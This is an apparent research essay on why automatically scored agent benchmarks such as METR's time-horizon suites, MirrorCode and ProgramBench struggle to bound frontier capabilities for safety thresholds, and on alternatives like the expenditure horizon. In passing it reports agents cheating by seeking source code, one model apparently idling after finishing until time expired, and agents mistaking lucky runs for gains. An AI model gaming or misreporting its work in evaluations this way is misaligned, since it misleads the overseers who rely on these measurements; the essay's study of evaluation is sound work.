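When an agent's ability is near the limit of what a suite's longest tasks can measure, the suite can still give a lower bound on that ability, but it can no longer give an upper bound.

A lower bound on an agent's abilities can be enough to show that a forecast needs to change. In January 2026, Cotra forecast that the best horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a one in five chance of more than 40 hours. Seven weeks later, in early March, Cotra thought this was much too low, based on the tasks that Opus 4.6 had solved rather than its estimated horizon. The suite had 19 software tasks with estimated lengths above eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, including four reliably. This is a modest lower bound, because solving a task some of the time is a weaker standard than solving it in half of all runs, but it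 doesn't depend on a fitted curve.

Safety decisions have relied more on upper bounds on what a model can do. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have policies that name dangerous capabilities and call for stronger safeguards when a model reaches them. To release a model without those safeguards, a company wants evidence that the model can't do the dangerous thing. A lower bound can show that a model has crossed a threshold, but it can't show that a model falls short of one, because the model might be able to do more. When Opus 4.6 passed the tests Anthropic had used to rule out one such capability in earlier models, the company turned to a survey of its own researchers.

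Undetected cheating and leaked answers produce false successes, which make a lower bound too high. An upper bound becomes too low when the agent fails for reasons unrelated to its ability, such as a broken task, a limit on how much text it may process, or poor supporting software. METR saw the effect of supporting software when it moved its tests from one system to another. GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher with the old system. On the same tasks, o3's horizon was 94 minutes with the old system and 78 with the new one, though random variation could account for part of the gap. A determined user might find a better setup than either, so an evaluator who wants a safe upper bound has to try hard to make the agent succeed.

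An upper bound on one suite also doesn't apply to other work. The interval for Opus 4.6 ended at 66 hours, but Cotra thought agents already had horizons above 100 hours on some very precisely specified software projects, such as writing a web browser.

A team of agents might complete projects that are too long for any one of them. Cotra suspects that many software projects of several person-months are collections of tasks that take a few weeks each. If that were entirely true, agents that consistently completed 80-hour tasks could work on projects of any size, with some agents assigning the work and others doing it. A suite could then correctly show that no single agent had a one-month horizon, even though a company could use a team of them to finish month-long projects. Cotra doubts that this will fully work, because splitting up a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs to understand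 the whole might itself take two months. That seems right for projects with many connected parts, but the objection is weaker for work that already comes in separate pieces.

### Will benchmarks still rule anything out in 2027?

One METR researcher, writing in a personal capacity in early 2026, predicted that by the middle of 2027 no benchmark from 2026 or earlier could rule out dangerous capabilities in the best models, if progress continued at the same rate. The researcher noted that in early 2025, new tests kept replacing the ones models had mastered, and there was always something the best model clearly couldn't do. A year later, the time horizon suite was running out of such tasks, and many academic benchmarks were also close to their limits. Harder tests cost more and take longer to build, so models may master them before they are finished.

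The longest tasks in TH1.1 take about 30 hours. If the time horizon doubles every 131 days, it would grow from 12 hours in February 2026 to about 165 hours by the end of June 2027. An agent with that horizon and a slope of 0.6 would solve a 30-hour task more than 80% of the time. There would be too few failures to set an upper bound on its horizon, and more testing on the same tasks would not change that.

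The substitutes also have problems. Studies of how much AI helps people with real work can take months, and by then newer models are out. Outside forecasters may not know enough about the newest systems, and outsiders have reason to distrust a company's survey of its own staff. The researcher was left hoping that independent auditors would get access to companies' internal information and publish summaries.

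METR has since tried this at Anthropic. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for them. Anthropic said it was withholding confidential information that could help other AI developers. METR could disclose that there were redactions and describe roughly what they covered. Readers still have to trust METR's judgement, and even the people who saw the redacted evidence could plausibly interpret much of it in more than one way. This kind of access is valuable, but it doesn't give outsiders a result they can check, as a benchmark score does.

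One objection to the prediction is that harder benchmarks are still possible, just expensive. This is true, and METR's TH2, which has much longer tasks, is an example. But TH2 also dates from 2026, so the prediction covers it. TH2 will still give an upper bound in mid-2027 only if the best agents at that time fail a good share of its longest tasks.

Another reply is to use unsolved problems, such as open questions in mathematics, where people's abilities don't set the limit. But a published solution may end up in the training data of later models, so each problem is useful for only one round of testing. Failure to prove a theorem is also poor evidence about most other abilities.

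The most serious objection comes from work that people have to judge. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own staff's work. None of them, including the two at the top of its capability index, met Epoch AI's standard for an employee. In November, METR's staff likewise found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Judged work therefore still showed things the best models couldn't do in late 2026, when the old time horizon suite could no longer measure their limits.

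How much safety such failures provide depends on the capability. One of Anthropic's thresholds was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. An AI that fails at an essential part of a researcher's job can't fully automate it, so results like Hong's are evidence that a model lacks that capability, if Epoch AI's tasks resemble Anthropic's. They are almost irrelevant to whether a model can break into a computer network, which may not require the judgement needed to write a good report. The prediction that no benchmark will rule out dangerous capabilities therefore seems too strong in general, though about right for suites of automatically scored software tasks.

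The METR researcher's last point is harder to answer. The search for an upper bound assumes that models are still below the dangerous level. If they keep improving, they will eventually reach that level, and an accurate test will detect it. A better benchmark would still be useful then, but it could no longer provide reassurance that models are below the dangerous level.

### Getting more range from the same tasks

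When an agent's 50% horizon nears the length of the suite's longest tasks, an evaluator could report the 80% horizon instead, which is shorter and so reaches that limit later. The 80% horizon of Opus 4.6 was a little over an hour, well within the range of task lengths in TH1.1. For an agent with a slope of 0.6, the 80% horizon reaches eight hours when the 50% horizon is about 40 hours, and 16 hours when the 50% horizon is about 79 hours. If horizons double every 131 days, tracking the 80% horizon to one of those points would allow about six to ten more months of measurement than stopping at a 50% horizon of 16 hours.

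The lower end of that range is more realistic, because showing a high success rate takes more tasks. An agent has to solve 14 out of 14 tasks before an evaluator can be 95% confident that its success rate is above 80%, but TH1.1 has only five tasks of 16 hours or more.

METR reads the 80% horizon off the same two-parameter curve as the 50% horizon. An agent that gets better at very hard tasks can therefore end up with a lower 80% horizon, because its new successes flatten the curve. For Opus 4.6, reasonable curves gave 80% horizons that differed by a factor of two, a wider spread than at 50%. Converting an 80% horizon to a 50% horizon requires the curve's slope, which is poorly known near the suite's ceiling.

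Horizons at higher reliability levels can't be measured yet. METR estimates that a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task lengths. The formula for perfect scores gives the same number, since an agent must solve about 300 tasks in a row to show a rate above 99%. The tasks would also have to be almost free of errors. If 2% of them were broken, no agent could score above 98%, and the fit would give every model a 99% horizon of zero. The tasks would also be short, since with a slope of 0.6, an agent with a 12-hour horizon reaches 99% only on tasks of less than four minutes. Such a measurement might matter to someone deciding what to delegate, but it would cover tasks far shorter than month-long work.

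More runs per task barely improve the estimate of an agent's average success rate, because runs on the same task mostly have the same result. GPT-5 always solved a third of tasks, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If its odds on the mixed tasks were even, going from six runs per task to an unlimited number would reduce the error in its average success rate by only 4%, while doubling the number of tasks would reduce it by 29%. If an agent succeeded in all six runs of each of five tasks, someone who treated the 30 runs as independent would see proof of a success rate above 90%, even though the evidence comes from only five tasks. Extra runs do help to show which tasks an agent solves reliably and which it solves by luck.

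Better statistics can improve the estimate but don't extend the range of task lengths tested. Giving all models the same slope is probably the best available change, since the failures of weaker models then help determine the curve for stronger ones. This assumes that the strongest agents' success falls off with task length as weaker agents' does, which can't be checked when the strongest agents fail so few tasks. The more flexible curves of Nguyen and Fithian nearly coincide with the simpler ones for the strongest models. Dropping the assumed shape altogether reveals the gap in the data. When METR added random errors to the task lengths and fitted Opus 4.6 with a curve that followed the local success rate, the curve sometimes never fell to 50%, so it gave no horizon.

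Comparisons between models are somewhat more reliable than estimates of each model's time horizon, because a suite that is too easy inflates every model's estimate. METR says the error in a comparison is a bit smaller. Near the suite's ceiling, an evaluator may be able to say with some confidence that a new model is better than the last one without knowing whether its horizon is 15 hours or 50. Comparisons lose this advantage when both models solve nearly every task.

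Adding long tasks can narrow the uncertainty in an estimated horizon. When METR went from 14 tasks of eight hours or more to 31, the upper end of the confidence interval for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimated horizon to 2.3 times, even though most of the new task lengths were estimates. Only tasks that agents still fail can increase the longest horizon a suite can measure, but an evaluator may not need many of them to get an upper bound. If an agent failed all five of five month-long tasks, its success rate on such tasks would be below 45% with 95% confidence, so its 50% horizon would be less than a month. The limit would be about the same if it solved five of 20 tasks. Ruling out a one-month horizon therefore takes far fewer tasks than measuring one, provided that the tasks really take a month and that the agent's failures aren't caused by problems with the tasks or the test setup.

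## Whether task building can keep pace with growing horizons

A month-long task is useful only if somebody finishes building it before agents can do it. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues estimated that the horizon of the best models doubles every 3.6 months, with a 95% interval of 2.1 to 4.9 months. METR's earlier estimate on TH1.1 was 4.3 months (131 days). At the new rate, horizons grow about tenfold in a year, and a new task suite may take roughly that long to build.

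### A year of building

If a suite takes b months to build and the horizon doubles every d months, the horizon grows in the meantime by a factor of

growth = 2^(b/d)

If a suite takes a year to build and the best horizon doubles every 3.6 months, the horizon grows by a factor of 2^3.33, or about 10, in that time. The ends of METR's interval for the doubling time give factors of about 5 and 50. The table starts from 27 hours, the longest horizon that Kinniment and colleagues measured for a public model, and shows what the best horizon would be when the suite is ready.

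| Time to build | Doubling every 4.9 months | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 2.1 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 63 hours | 86 hours | 196 hours |
| 12 months | 147 hours | 272 hours | 1,420 hours |
| 18 months | 344 hours | 864 hours | 10,300 hours |

A slow build also makes it harder to know how long the tasks should be. The horizon in the fast case is three times that in the slow case after six months, and 30 times after 18 months. Someone who starts an 18-month project today can't tell whether its tasks should take two work-months or five work-years.

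To stay useful for a year after its release, the suite would also need tasks of about 2,700 hours, or 16 work-months, if horizons grow at the middle rate. Two successful baselines for each of 50 tasks would take 2,700 hours of human work if the tasks are 27 hours long, 27,000 hours if they are as long as next year's horizon, and 270,000 hours if they are as long as the horizon a year later. At METR's hourly rates, 270,000 hours would cost between $54 million and $95 million, not counting failed attempts. A person who started one of the 2,700-hour tasks today would finish in 16 months, four months after the suite is due.

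Growth may slow. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, a post written after TH1.1's release, also put growth at about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. It predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of spending on computing. METR's November estimate does not show a slowdown yet. If growth fell back to threefold a year, a suite begun today would need to measure a horizon of about 80 hours a year from now, which is much more manageable.

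### What TH2 achieved

TH2's longest tasks take an estimated 200 hours, compared with about 30 in TH1.1, an increase of 2.7 doublings. METR released the two suites 9.7 months apart. Horizons that double every 3.6 months also double 2.7 times in that period, so METR's longest tasks have grown almost exactly as fast as the horizons they are meant to measure.

It managed this by skipping most of the human timing. For TH1.1, METR took all 73 added tasks from existing HCAST tasks it had left out of the original paper. TH2 adds far longer tasks than those, as well as more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America, and only three of the longer tasks have formal baselines. If METR repeats the same interval and the same increase in task length, its next suite will arrive in September 2027 with tasks of about 1,300 hours. A task of that length takes one person eight months of full-time work, so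 anyone METR wanted to time would have to start within two months of TH2's release.

METR also went more than six months without a suite that could measure the best models' horizons with any precision. It warned on 8 May that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, and TH2 appeared on 20 November. At the estimated rate, horizons more than tripled in that time.

The best public model reached a time horizon of 27 hours on TH2's automatically checkable tasks. Kinniment and colleagues also report that, on coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested.

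The 27-hour figure implies slower growth than METR's estimate when compared with the 12-hour horizon that Claude Opus 4.6 had in February. If the 27-hour model came out around September, the horizon doubled only 1.2 times in seven months, or once every six months. But METR's correction for errors in task length had reduced the Opus figure to 7 hours 38 minutes, and starting from there gives a doubling time of 3.8 months, close to METR's estimate. This is a small reason to think that 12 hours was too high, though two suites with different tasks could disagree for other reasons.

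#### July 2027

Kinniment and colleagues naively extend the trend and project that the 50% horizon will reach 200 hours in July 2027. A simple calculation gives early October instead, since going from 27 to 200 hours takes 2.9 doublings, or 10.4 months, counted from METR's report.

The starting date probably explains most of the difference. METR plots each horizon against the model's release date, which is weeks or months before METR publishes the result. Counting back 10.4 months from mid-July 2027 gives early September 2026, a plausible release date for a model in a November report. A fitted trend line also needn't pass through the best model, so it may reach 200 hours somewhat earlier or later than a calculation that starts from that model. With the same September start, the ends of METR's interval give March and November 2027.

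The trend line may also help explain why press reports gave a larger number than 27 hours. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information for the claim that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. The measured 27 hours is less than three and a half working days. But a line that reaches 200 hours in mid-July would have been at about 45 hours when METR published its report, so "a work week" fairly describes the trend at that point. It is a generous description of the best measured public model, and it omits that the model fails half the time on tasks at its horizon.

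TH2 will probably stop giving reliable readings well before July. METR's warning about TH1.1 came at a horizon of 16 hours, a little over half the length of its longest tasks. If TH2 has similarly few tasks near its maximum length, its readings will become unreliable at about 107 hours, a horizon the trend reaches in early April 2027. To prevent another gap, a replacement begun on the day of TH2's release would have to be ready in less than five months.

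### Where the building time goes

The task author first writes the specification, meaning the instructions and a rule for what counts as finished. For a 200-hour task, the author has to settle that rule without having done the work, and any ambiguity may affect weeks of a worker's decisions. The author then sets up the environment, a computer with the right files, programs and permissions, which has to keep working for the whole attempt.

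Once a task is written, someone has to check that it is possible and that the scoring program accepts good solutions. The only thorough check is to do the task, which takes a morning for a one-hour task and five weeks for a 200-hour task. If the tester finds a serious fault near the end, a second full check takes another five weeks. Horizons grow by more than half during those ten weeks. Extra staff can't shorten the ten weeks much, because the second check has to wait for the first.

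Writing tasks may be the easy part. One contributor to HCAST spent less than 20 hours making a task that takes people about 20 hours, and most of that effort went into meeting METR's required format and recruiting and managing a tester. If that ratio holds, writing fifty 200-hour tasks would take up to 10,000 hours, but fifty people could each write one at the same time.

METR's staff are less optimistic. *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR*, a post from April 2026, asked why METR hadn't simply added more long tasks, since it had the money. In one reply, METR's staff said the incomplete set of baselines for HCAST and RE-Bench had taken several researcher-years. They predicted that building and timing tasks would become exponentially harder while the results became less valid, partly because most tasks of more than 16 hours aren't fully self-contained.

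Keeping tasks private slows the work further. METR does this for most of its tasks so that their solutions don't end up in training data. To test a model with downloadable weights, it has to find a provider that stores no data and runs the model correctly. Private tasks also have fewer outside readers who might notice a mistake.

Tasks may still need repair after release. For TH1.1, METR removed or changed 40% of the tasks in a suite it had already used in a published paper. Among the changed tasks, it revised only the definition for 27, only the human time estimate for 13, and both for another 13. A new definition can invalidate an old human time, which wastes far more work if the attempt took five weeks than if it took two hours.

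### Running the agents

METR first tries a new model on a small set of practice tasks to choose the scaffold (the software that gives the model its tools) and fix failures unrelated to the model's ability. In theory the main runs take only a day, but the infrastructure breaks and tasks turn out to need fixing, which is partly why an evaluation takes a week or two. Horizons grow by less than 10% in two weeks, so this delay was minor for TH1.1.

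Longer tasks also make evaluations more expensive to run. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, a benchmark described below, includes a run that lasted 19 days and cost $2,600. If the infrastructure fails on day 18 of such a run, the evaluator may have to start again. A more typical success, on a task that would take a person several weeks, took 14 hours and cost $251. At those two prices, six runs on each of 50 month-long tasks would cost $75,000 to $780,000 per model. This is much cheaper than timing people, but an evaluator has to pay it again for each new model.

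Paying for a long run doesn't guarantee that the agent will work for all of it. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked agents to work on tasks for set periods, from about a minute to 60 hours. When asked to work for the longest period set for each task, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 stopped early in 89% of runs, typically after about 30% of the requested time. GPT-6 Astra was much more punctual, finishing 63% of all its runs within 5% of the requested time. But in 14 of 158 reviewed runs, it appeared to finish the task and then sleep until time was up.

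When measuring long horizons, stopping early is the more worrying fault. An agent that quits after a third of its budget may lack the ability to finish or may have wrongly judged that it was done. An evaluator can find out by telling it to continue, but this adds running time and gives the agent help that METR's baseliners didn't get. But Fable responded better to longer requests on open-ended work, including two public METR tasks, so the problem may be smaller on the tasks that matter here.

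### Copying existing programs

The most productive shortcut so far has been to ask agents to rebuild existing software. The original program supplies both the specification and the answer key, since a correct copy gives the same output for the same input. An evaluator can make harder tasks just by choosing bigger programs.

Epoch AI developed MirrorCode with METR, which also funded the work through a grant. The agent has to write its own version of each of 25 target programs, which range from small utilities to interpreters (programs that run code written in a programming language). It gets the documentation, some example tests and a copy of the program that it can run but not read, and it has no internet access. A task counts as solved only if the agent's version exactly reproduces the original's output on hundreds or thousands of tests. Epoch AI hides an average of 34% of these tests so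 that the agent can't just store the answers.

One target is gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code. Epoch AI believes an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks to rebuild it. Claude Opus 4.7 did it in the 14-hour, $251 run mentioned above. The best copies passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, so they fail under the strict rule, although Epoch AI reasonably treats them as nearly perfect.

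*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to far more programs. It turns 200 open-source projects into tasks. The projects have a median size of 8,635 lines and a maximum of 2.7 million. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did most of the construction work. It compiled each program, wrote tests by trying different inputs, and removed anything from the documentation that revealed how the program worked. Where Yang and colleagues compared these tests with the developers' own, the two sets exercised broadly similar shares of the code. The method needs only a project that produces a working program, so adding tasks is easy.

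Opus 4.7 scored 56% on MirrorCode, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days on a single MirrorCode*, but 0% on ProgramBench. None of the nine models tested on ProgramBench passed every test for any program. Opus 4.7 came closest, passing at least 95% of the tests on 3% of the tasks.

The choice of programs may account for part of the gap, but the conditions also differed. ProgramBench limited each run to six hours and 1,000 steps, and Opus 4.7 averaged only 93 model calls and $3.81 per task, so it usually stopped long before the step limit. On MirrorCode it could spend hundreds of times as much. MirrorCode also lets agents score their code on the visible tests as often as they like, while ProgramBench hides all its tests. In October, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko still found many ProgramBench tasks that the best agents couldn't complete, but it is unclear how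 much of the difficulty is due to the length of the work and how much to the lack of feedback.

Neither benchmark supplies reliable human times. Yang and colleagues describe their programs by lines of code, files and contributors, which don't convert easily into hours. In the Epoch AI podcast interview *Are AI benchmarks doomed*, MirrorCode's lead developer, Tom Adamczewski, calls the benchmark's human times guesses. The estimate for gotree ranges from 2 to 17 weeks, which is three doublings, or 11 months of progress at METR's rate. If every task in a suite were this uncertain and the errors ran in the same direction, the date when agents reached a one-month horizon would be uncertain by most of a year, even with a perfect record of which tasks they solved.

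The source code of many of these programs was probably also in the models' training data. Epoch AI screened for memorised programs and found that agents solved some that showed no sign of memorisation and failed some that did, so memorisation can't fully explain their success. Yang and colleagues gave agents internet access but forbade them to look up the source code. Their automated judges flagged 20 to 36% of tasks for cheating by the three stronger models, but the judges disagreed on 40 to 57% of tasks. Blocking the internet was the sensible response, though it also removes a tool most programmers use every day.

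Copying a program is also easy to check, and agents are unusually good at easily checked work. LawrenceC, who works at METR, replied to the April post that MirrorCode was less representative of METR's existing tasks than expected and that models seemed to have partly saturated it during its development. Adamczewski had expected it to be very hard, but many of the early tasks were soon too easy. Larger tasks are possible, up to copying the Linux kernel, which has tens of millions of lines. They could at least show how far agents can get when told exactly what to do.

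### Other ways to go faster

An evaluator could build fewer tasks and make them longer. Short tasks reveal little about the best models, as the April post points out. Opus 4.6 succeeded 98% of the time on the 82 TH1.1 tasks that take people less than four minutes. Dropping those would save over a third of the runs but almost no building time. Making only five or ten month-long tasks would save far more building time, and if agents failed all of them, that would rule out a one-month horizon. But a fault in any one task would matter much more. If 40% of five new tasks needed repair, as in TH1, two would be unsound, and the results would not show whether a task was impossible or just too hard for the agent.

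Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch AI's benchmarking team, also recommends starting small. Builders can publish a few hard examples early, see how models do, and abandon the project if the examples are too easy. He would begin by spending half a day trying to get an AI to do the task. This test would prevent some years of wasted work, but it works less well for month-long tasks, because half a day may not show whether an agent would succeed after two weeks.

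AI can do some of the task building, as it did for ProgramBench. Adamczewski reluctantly guesses that AI doubles the speed of such work. If it doubled the speed of every step, a 12-month project would take six months, and horizons would grow threefold in that time instead of tenfold. But if four of the 12 months go to people doing the tasks without AI, and AI halves only the other eight, the project takes eight months and horizons grow almost fivefold. Faster work also doesn't supply good ideas for tasks. Burnham found AI systems poor at finding suitable problems for a benchmark of unsolved mathematics, and METR's staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

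Evaluators could also pool their tasks. If every benchmark reported how long people took, how skilled they were and what their time would cost, researchers could compute horizons from many benchmarks together, and no single organisation would have to pay for all the baselines. Reporting this data would be a cheap improvement, and I see no good argument against it.

Combining the results would be harder. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko drew their 222 tasks from 18 benchmarks, and only 11 of the benchmarks define a pass. Somebody would have to choose a pass mark for the other seven before their tasks could be used to estimate a horizon. The benchmarks also cover very different kinds of work, so a pooled horizon could rise or fall just because the mixture of tasks changed.

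More money would help with whatever people can do in parallel. Adamczewski, the main engineer on MirrorCode, thinks three engineers would have sped it up a lot. Burnham suggests thinking of the benchmarking budget as a percentage of AI companies' revenue, which would make even the largest sums above look affordable. But LawrenceC replied that long tasks are hard to make and that making them takes more than money. Fifty teams can write fifty tasks at once, but someone still has to spend five weeks, or eight months, finding out whether each task works.

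Evaluators could probably keep producing longer software tasks for another suite or two if they had enough engineers and mostly estimated how long the tasks take people. They will fall behind first on timing people doing those tasks. The METR reply that predicted task building would get exponentially harder also said it was plausible that in 2027 METR would be able to tell whether AI makes researchers ten times as productive, but not whether the AI's time horizon exceeds 200 hours.

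## Measurements that need no month-long human comparison

Evaluators can avoid timing people for a month by comparing what an agent and a person achieve for the same money, giving agents problems that nobody has solved, or studying the work that companies already hand to agents.

### The expenditure horizon

A time horizon counts each run as a success or a failure, regardless of its cost. In July 2026 METR proposed the expenditure horizon, which is the budget at which an agent and a person make equal progress on the same problem. It applies to optimisation problems, where the aim is to improve a number. The budget includes wages, the agent's use of its model and the computing for experiments.

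Let H(x) be the improvement that people achieve for x dollars and A(x) the improvement that an agent achieves. The expenditure horizon is the budget x* at which

A(x*) = H(x*)

Agents make more progress per dollar than people below x*, and less above it. The curves cross because agents have so far made quick gains and then slowed down, while people kept making progress at a steadier rate. METR compares the work to picking apples. An agent clears the low branches cheaply but can't reach the high ones, so a second run doesn't help much.

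The human curve can come from records of past progress, so nobody has to work on the problem for a month. METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on eight graphics processors. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contributors set 82 records and cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two.

METR asked two of the most productive contributors about six of their records. They had spent about 24 hours on each, much of it on ideas that failed. Together the six records made training 9.8% faster, so each 1% took about 14 hours of work. METR also had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the hours behind each record from the code and the discussion around it. Its estimates came to 10 hours per 1%, or 16 after METR corrected for the model's tendency to estimate fewer hours than the contributors reported. At $150 an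 hour, 16 hours cost $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500.

#### What the agents achieved

Six models then tried to beat record 78, from March 2026, which trained the model in about 85 seconds. Each could use 32 graphics processors and spend up to about $10,000 over five days. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to improve on the record, but their gains disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. Training times vary slightly from run to run, and these agents had mistaken lucky runs for improvements. The other four models had expenditure horizons of $600 to $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with a gain of about 1.5%. GPT-5.5 came second, with a gain of about 1% and a horizon of $2,300.

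The speedrun's maintainer would have accepted roughly 70% of these two agents' ideas, but those ideas accounted for only about 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and half of GPT-5.5's. Some of the unacceptable ideas worked only because the agent had tuned them to this exact target. The maintainer described the changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs" and less useful for training other models.

At $150 an hour, $3,300 buys 22 hours of labour, a little over half a work-week. A work-month costs about $25,000, and at METR's rate, people spending that much would make training about 10% faster. An agent would have to match that gain for the same money to have a one-month expenditure horizon. Opus 4.8 achieved less than a sixth of that gain. The conversion to hours is rough, though, because experiments made up 70 to 90% of the cost of most runs.

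The result also depends heavily on what a 1% gain costs people.

| Human cost of a 1% gain | Horizon of Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

Moving from the middle row to the top one shortens Opus 4.8's horizon by a factor of 27 and puts GPT-5.5 slightly ahead. METR thinks it probably underestimated the human cost, since it left out earlier research and general thinking about the problem. One contributor put such background work at about 500 hours over the year, or 28 hours for each of their 18 records. Counting that work would more than double the average of 24 hours per record. The agents' gains of 1 to 1.5% are therefore much better established than their horizons in dollars.

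Cheaper runs would raise the horizon only modestly. Suppose people gain 1% for every $2,500, and a hypothetical agent gains 0.5 · log₂(1 + x/250) percent for x dollars. The agent's horizon is about $5,700. Halving its costs raises the horizon to $7,400, while doubling its gains instead raises it to $14,800. METR suspects that its agents wasted a lot of computing, but reducing that waste would not give them better ideas.

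#### Is a month of speedrunning a month-long task?

At 24 hours of labour per record, a work-month on NanoGPT would produce about seven records. By METR's splitting test, this looks more like seven three-day tasks than one month-long task, although each record builds on the last. The expenditure horizon tests whether an agent keeps finding improvements after the easy ones are gone, as many long projects require, but not whether it can keep a complicated design consistent for weeks.

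The method also needs a problem with a single agreed measure of success, steady progress and cheap checks. NanoGPT has all of these. In a field where researchers make one breakthrough after months without visible progress, there is no smooth curve of human progress to compare agents with. Checks can also be expensive, as testing a new way of training a frontier model can cost millions of dollars. For suitable problems, however, the method is cheap, since six runs at $10,000 cost about as much as one or two month-long baselines at METR's rates.

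#### When the curves never cross

If an agent gained 1% for every $2,000 spent at every budget, it would always be ahead of people who need $2,500 for the same gain. The curves would never cross, so the agent would have no expenditure horizon.

The measure becomes unreliable before that point. When the two curves are almost parallel, a small error in either one moves the crossing a long way. If an agent is still ahead when its money runs out, the result is only a lower bound on its horizon. For example, an agent still ahead after $10,000 would have a horizon of at least 67 hours of labour, and testing whether it reaches a work-month would require runs costing two and a half times as much.

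METR suggests that evaluators should then report the cost of a further 1% gain by the agent, or how quickly its returns shrink. Losing the horizon would itself be important if it happened across all of AI research, because that research would then meet many companies' own definitions of automated, but it would mean much less on a single speedrun.

### Problems that nobody has solved

No human has solved an open mathematics problem, so it has no human completion time. FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, includes some of these problems, and the First Proof project collects others to give to AI systems. An agent that solves one can't have copied a published proof, and it has done something that at least some experts tried and failed to do.

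Solving an open math problem is strong evidence of an agent's ability, but it says little about how long the task would take a person. Mathematicians may have spent decades in total on a problem that someone could have solved in a week by trying the right approach. The length of the solution is also a poor guide, since a short proof can follow months of failed attempts. In the NanoGPT speedrun, one contributor reported 40 hours of reading and experiments for a fairly small code change, while the model used to estimate human effort put it at about seven hours.

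One solution also doesn't show how often the agent succeeds. An agent with a 1% chance per attempt has a 95% chance of solving a problem at least once in 300 attempts, if the attempts are independent. With a program that checks proofs, its developer can discard the failed attempts with little effort. Those failures may not matter to a mathematician who wants the theorem, but a 50% horizon requires success in half of all runs. Interpreting a success requires knowing how many problems the developer tried and how many attempts the agent made at each, but developers have more reason to publish solutions than failures.

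Somebody also has to check the results. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026) reports that OpenAI released mathematical results from an internal model on 6 October. Many of the proofs had formal versions, which a computer can check step by step. The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error undermined one argument and the work that depended on it, and it revised 14 others. An evaluator who counted the original manuscripts as successes would have needed to correct the score within a day.

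#### Why a problem works only once

Once a solution is published, later models may learn it in training or find it online. In METR's NanoGPT test, some agents first started from record 12, set in November 2024, but METR found that Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 could name later records. Opus 4.7 wrote during its run that it would apply "known speedrun improvements". METR left these runs out of its main results and started again from record 78. In the new runs, no model showed knowledge of later records.

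Organisers can learn more from each problem by giving a new batch to several models at the same time. None of the models has seen a solution, so the comparison is fair. Scores from different batches are harder to compare because the batches may differ in difficulty. Running an old model on both batches would help. If it solved five of ten problems in June but only two of ten in December, the December batch was probably harder, and a new model's score on it should be adjusted upward. With only ten problems per batch, the adjustment would be rough, and it still wouldn't show how many hours any problem takes.

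#### Why failure says little

An agent's failure on an open problem may show only that the problem is hard, since a person given a month would also fail at most open problems. Some remain unsolved because the conjecture is false, and others because they need mathematics that doesn't exist yet. Failure is more informative on a task that people have completed in a month, because it shows that the agent lacks something those people had.

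Suppose, hypothetically, that an agent with a one-month horizon solves 5% of the problems in a collection and an agent with a one-day horizon solves 1%. If each tries ten problems, the weaker agent will fail all of them about 90% of the time and the stronger agent about 60% of the time. The stronger agent is about four times as likely to solve at least one. Whenever both success rates are low, successes are far more informative about an agent's horizon than failures.

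Solving an open problem can refute the claim that agents can't do a certain kind of work, but open problems can't give an upper bound on an agent's time horizon. If specialists estimated in advance that a problem would take one of them several weeks, a solution would be some evidence that the agent can do work of that length. That evidence would apply mainly to mathematics, because proving theorems is a search with exact rules, whereas many month-long projects have no such rules for deciding what to try or when to stop.

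### What researchers hand over to agents

Companies that build AI can observe agents doing work that somebody actually wanted done. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported how often coding agents succeeded at tasks that the company's researchers gave them. An AI agent classified the tasks, and task length was the estimated time a person would need. The analysis included only tasks whose real outcome the classifier could find, and it left out uncertain cases. The trend chart also omits points with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

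Success rates generally rose between January and July. But in the last six months, a person intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI nevertheless said it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

A follow-up in November counted only success without human intervention. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that the rate for tasks estimated to take two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks estimated to take four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI used an updated method for this comparison, so the two reports don't form a single series.

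#### How reliable the classification is

Nobody timed people on these tasks. The estimates concern OpenAI's own projects, where the person who would otherwise do the work often knows the code. If the classifier's estimates assume such a person, a task rated at three hours could take one of METR's newcomers much longer. The NanoGPT estimates show that a model can misjudge effort from finished work, because finished work shows the solution and few of the dead ends.

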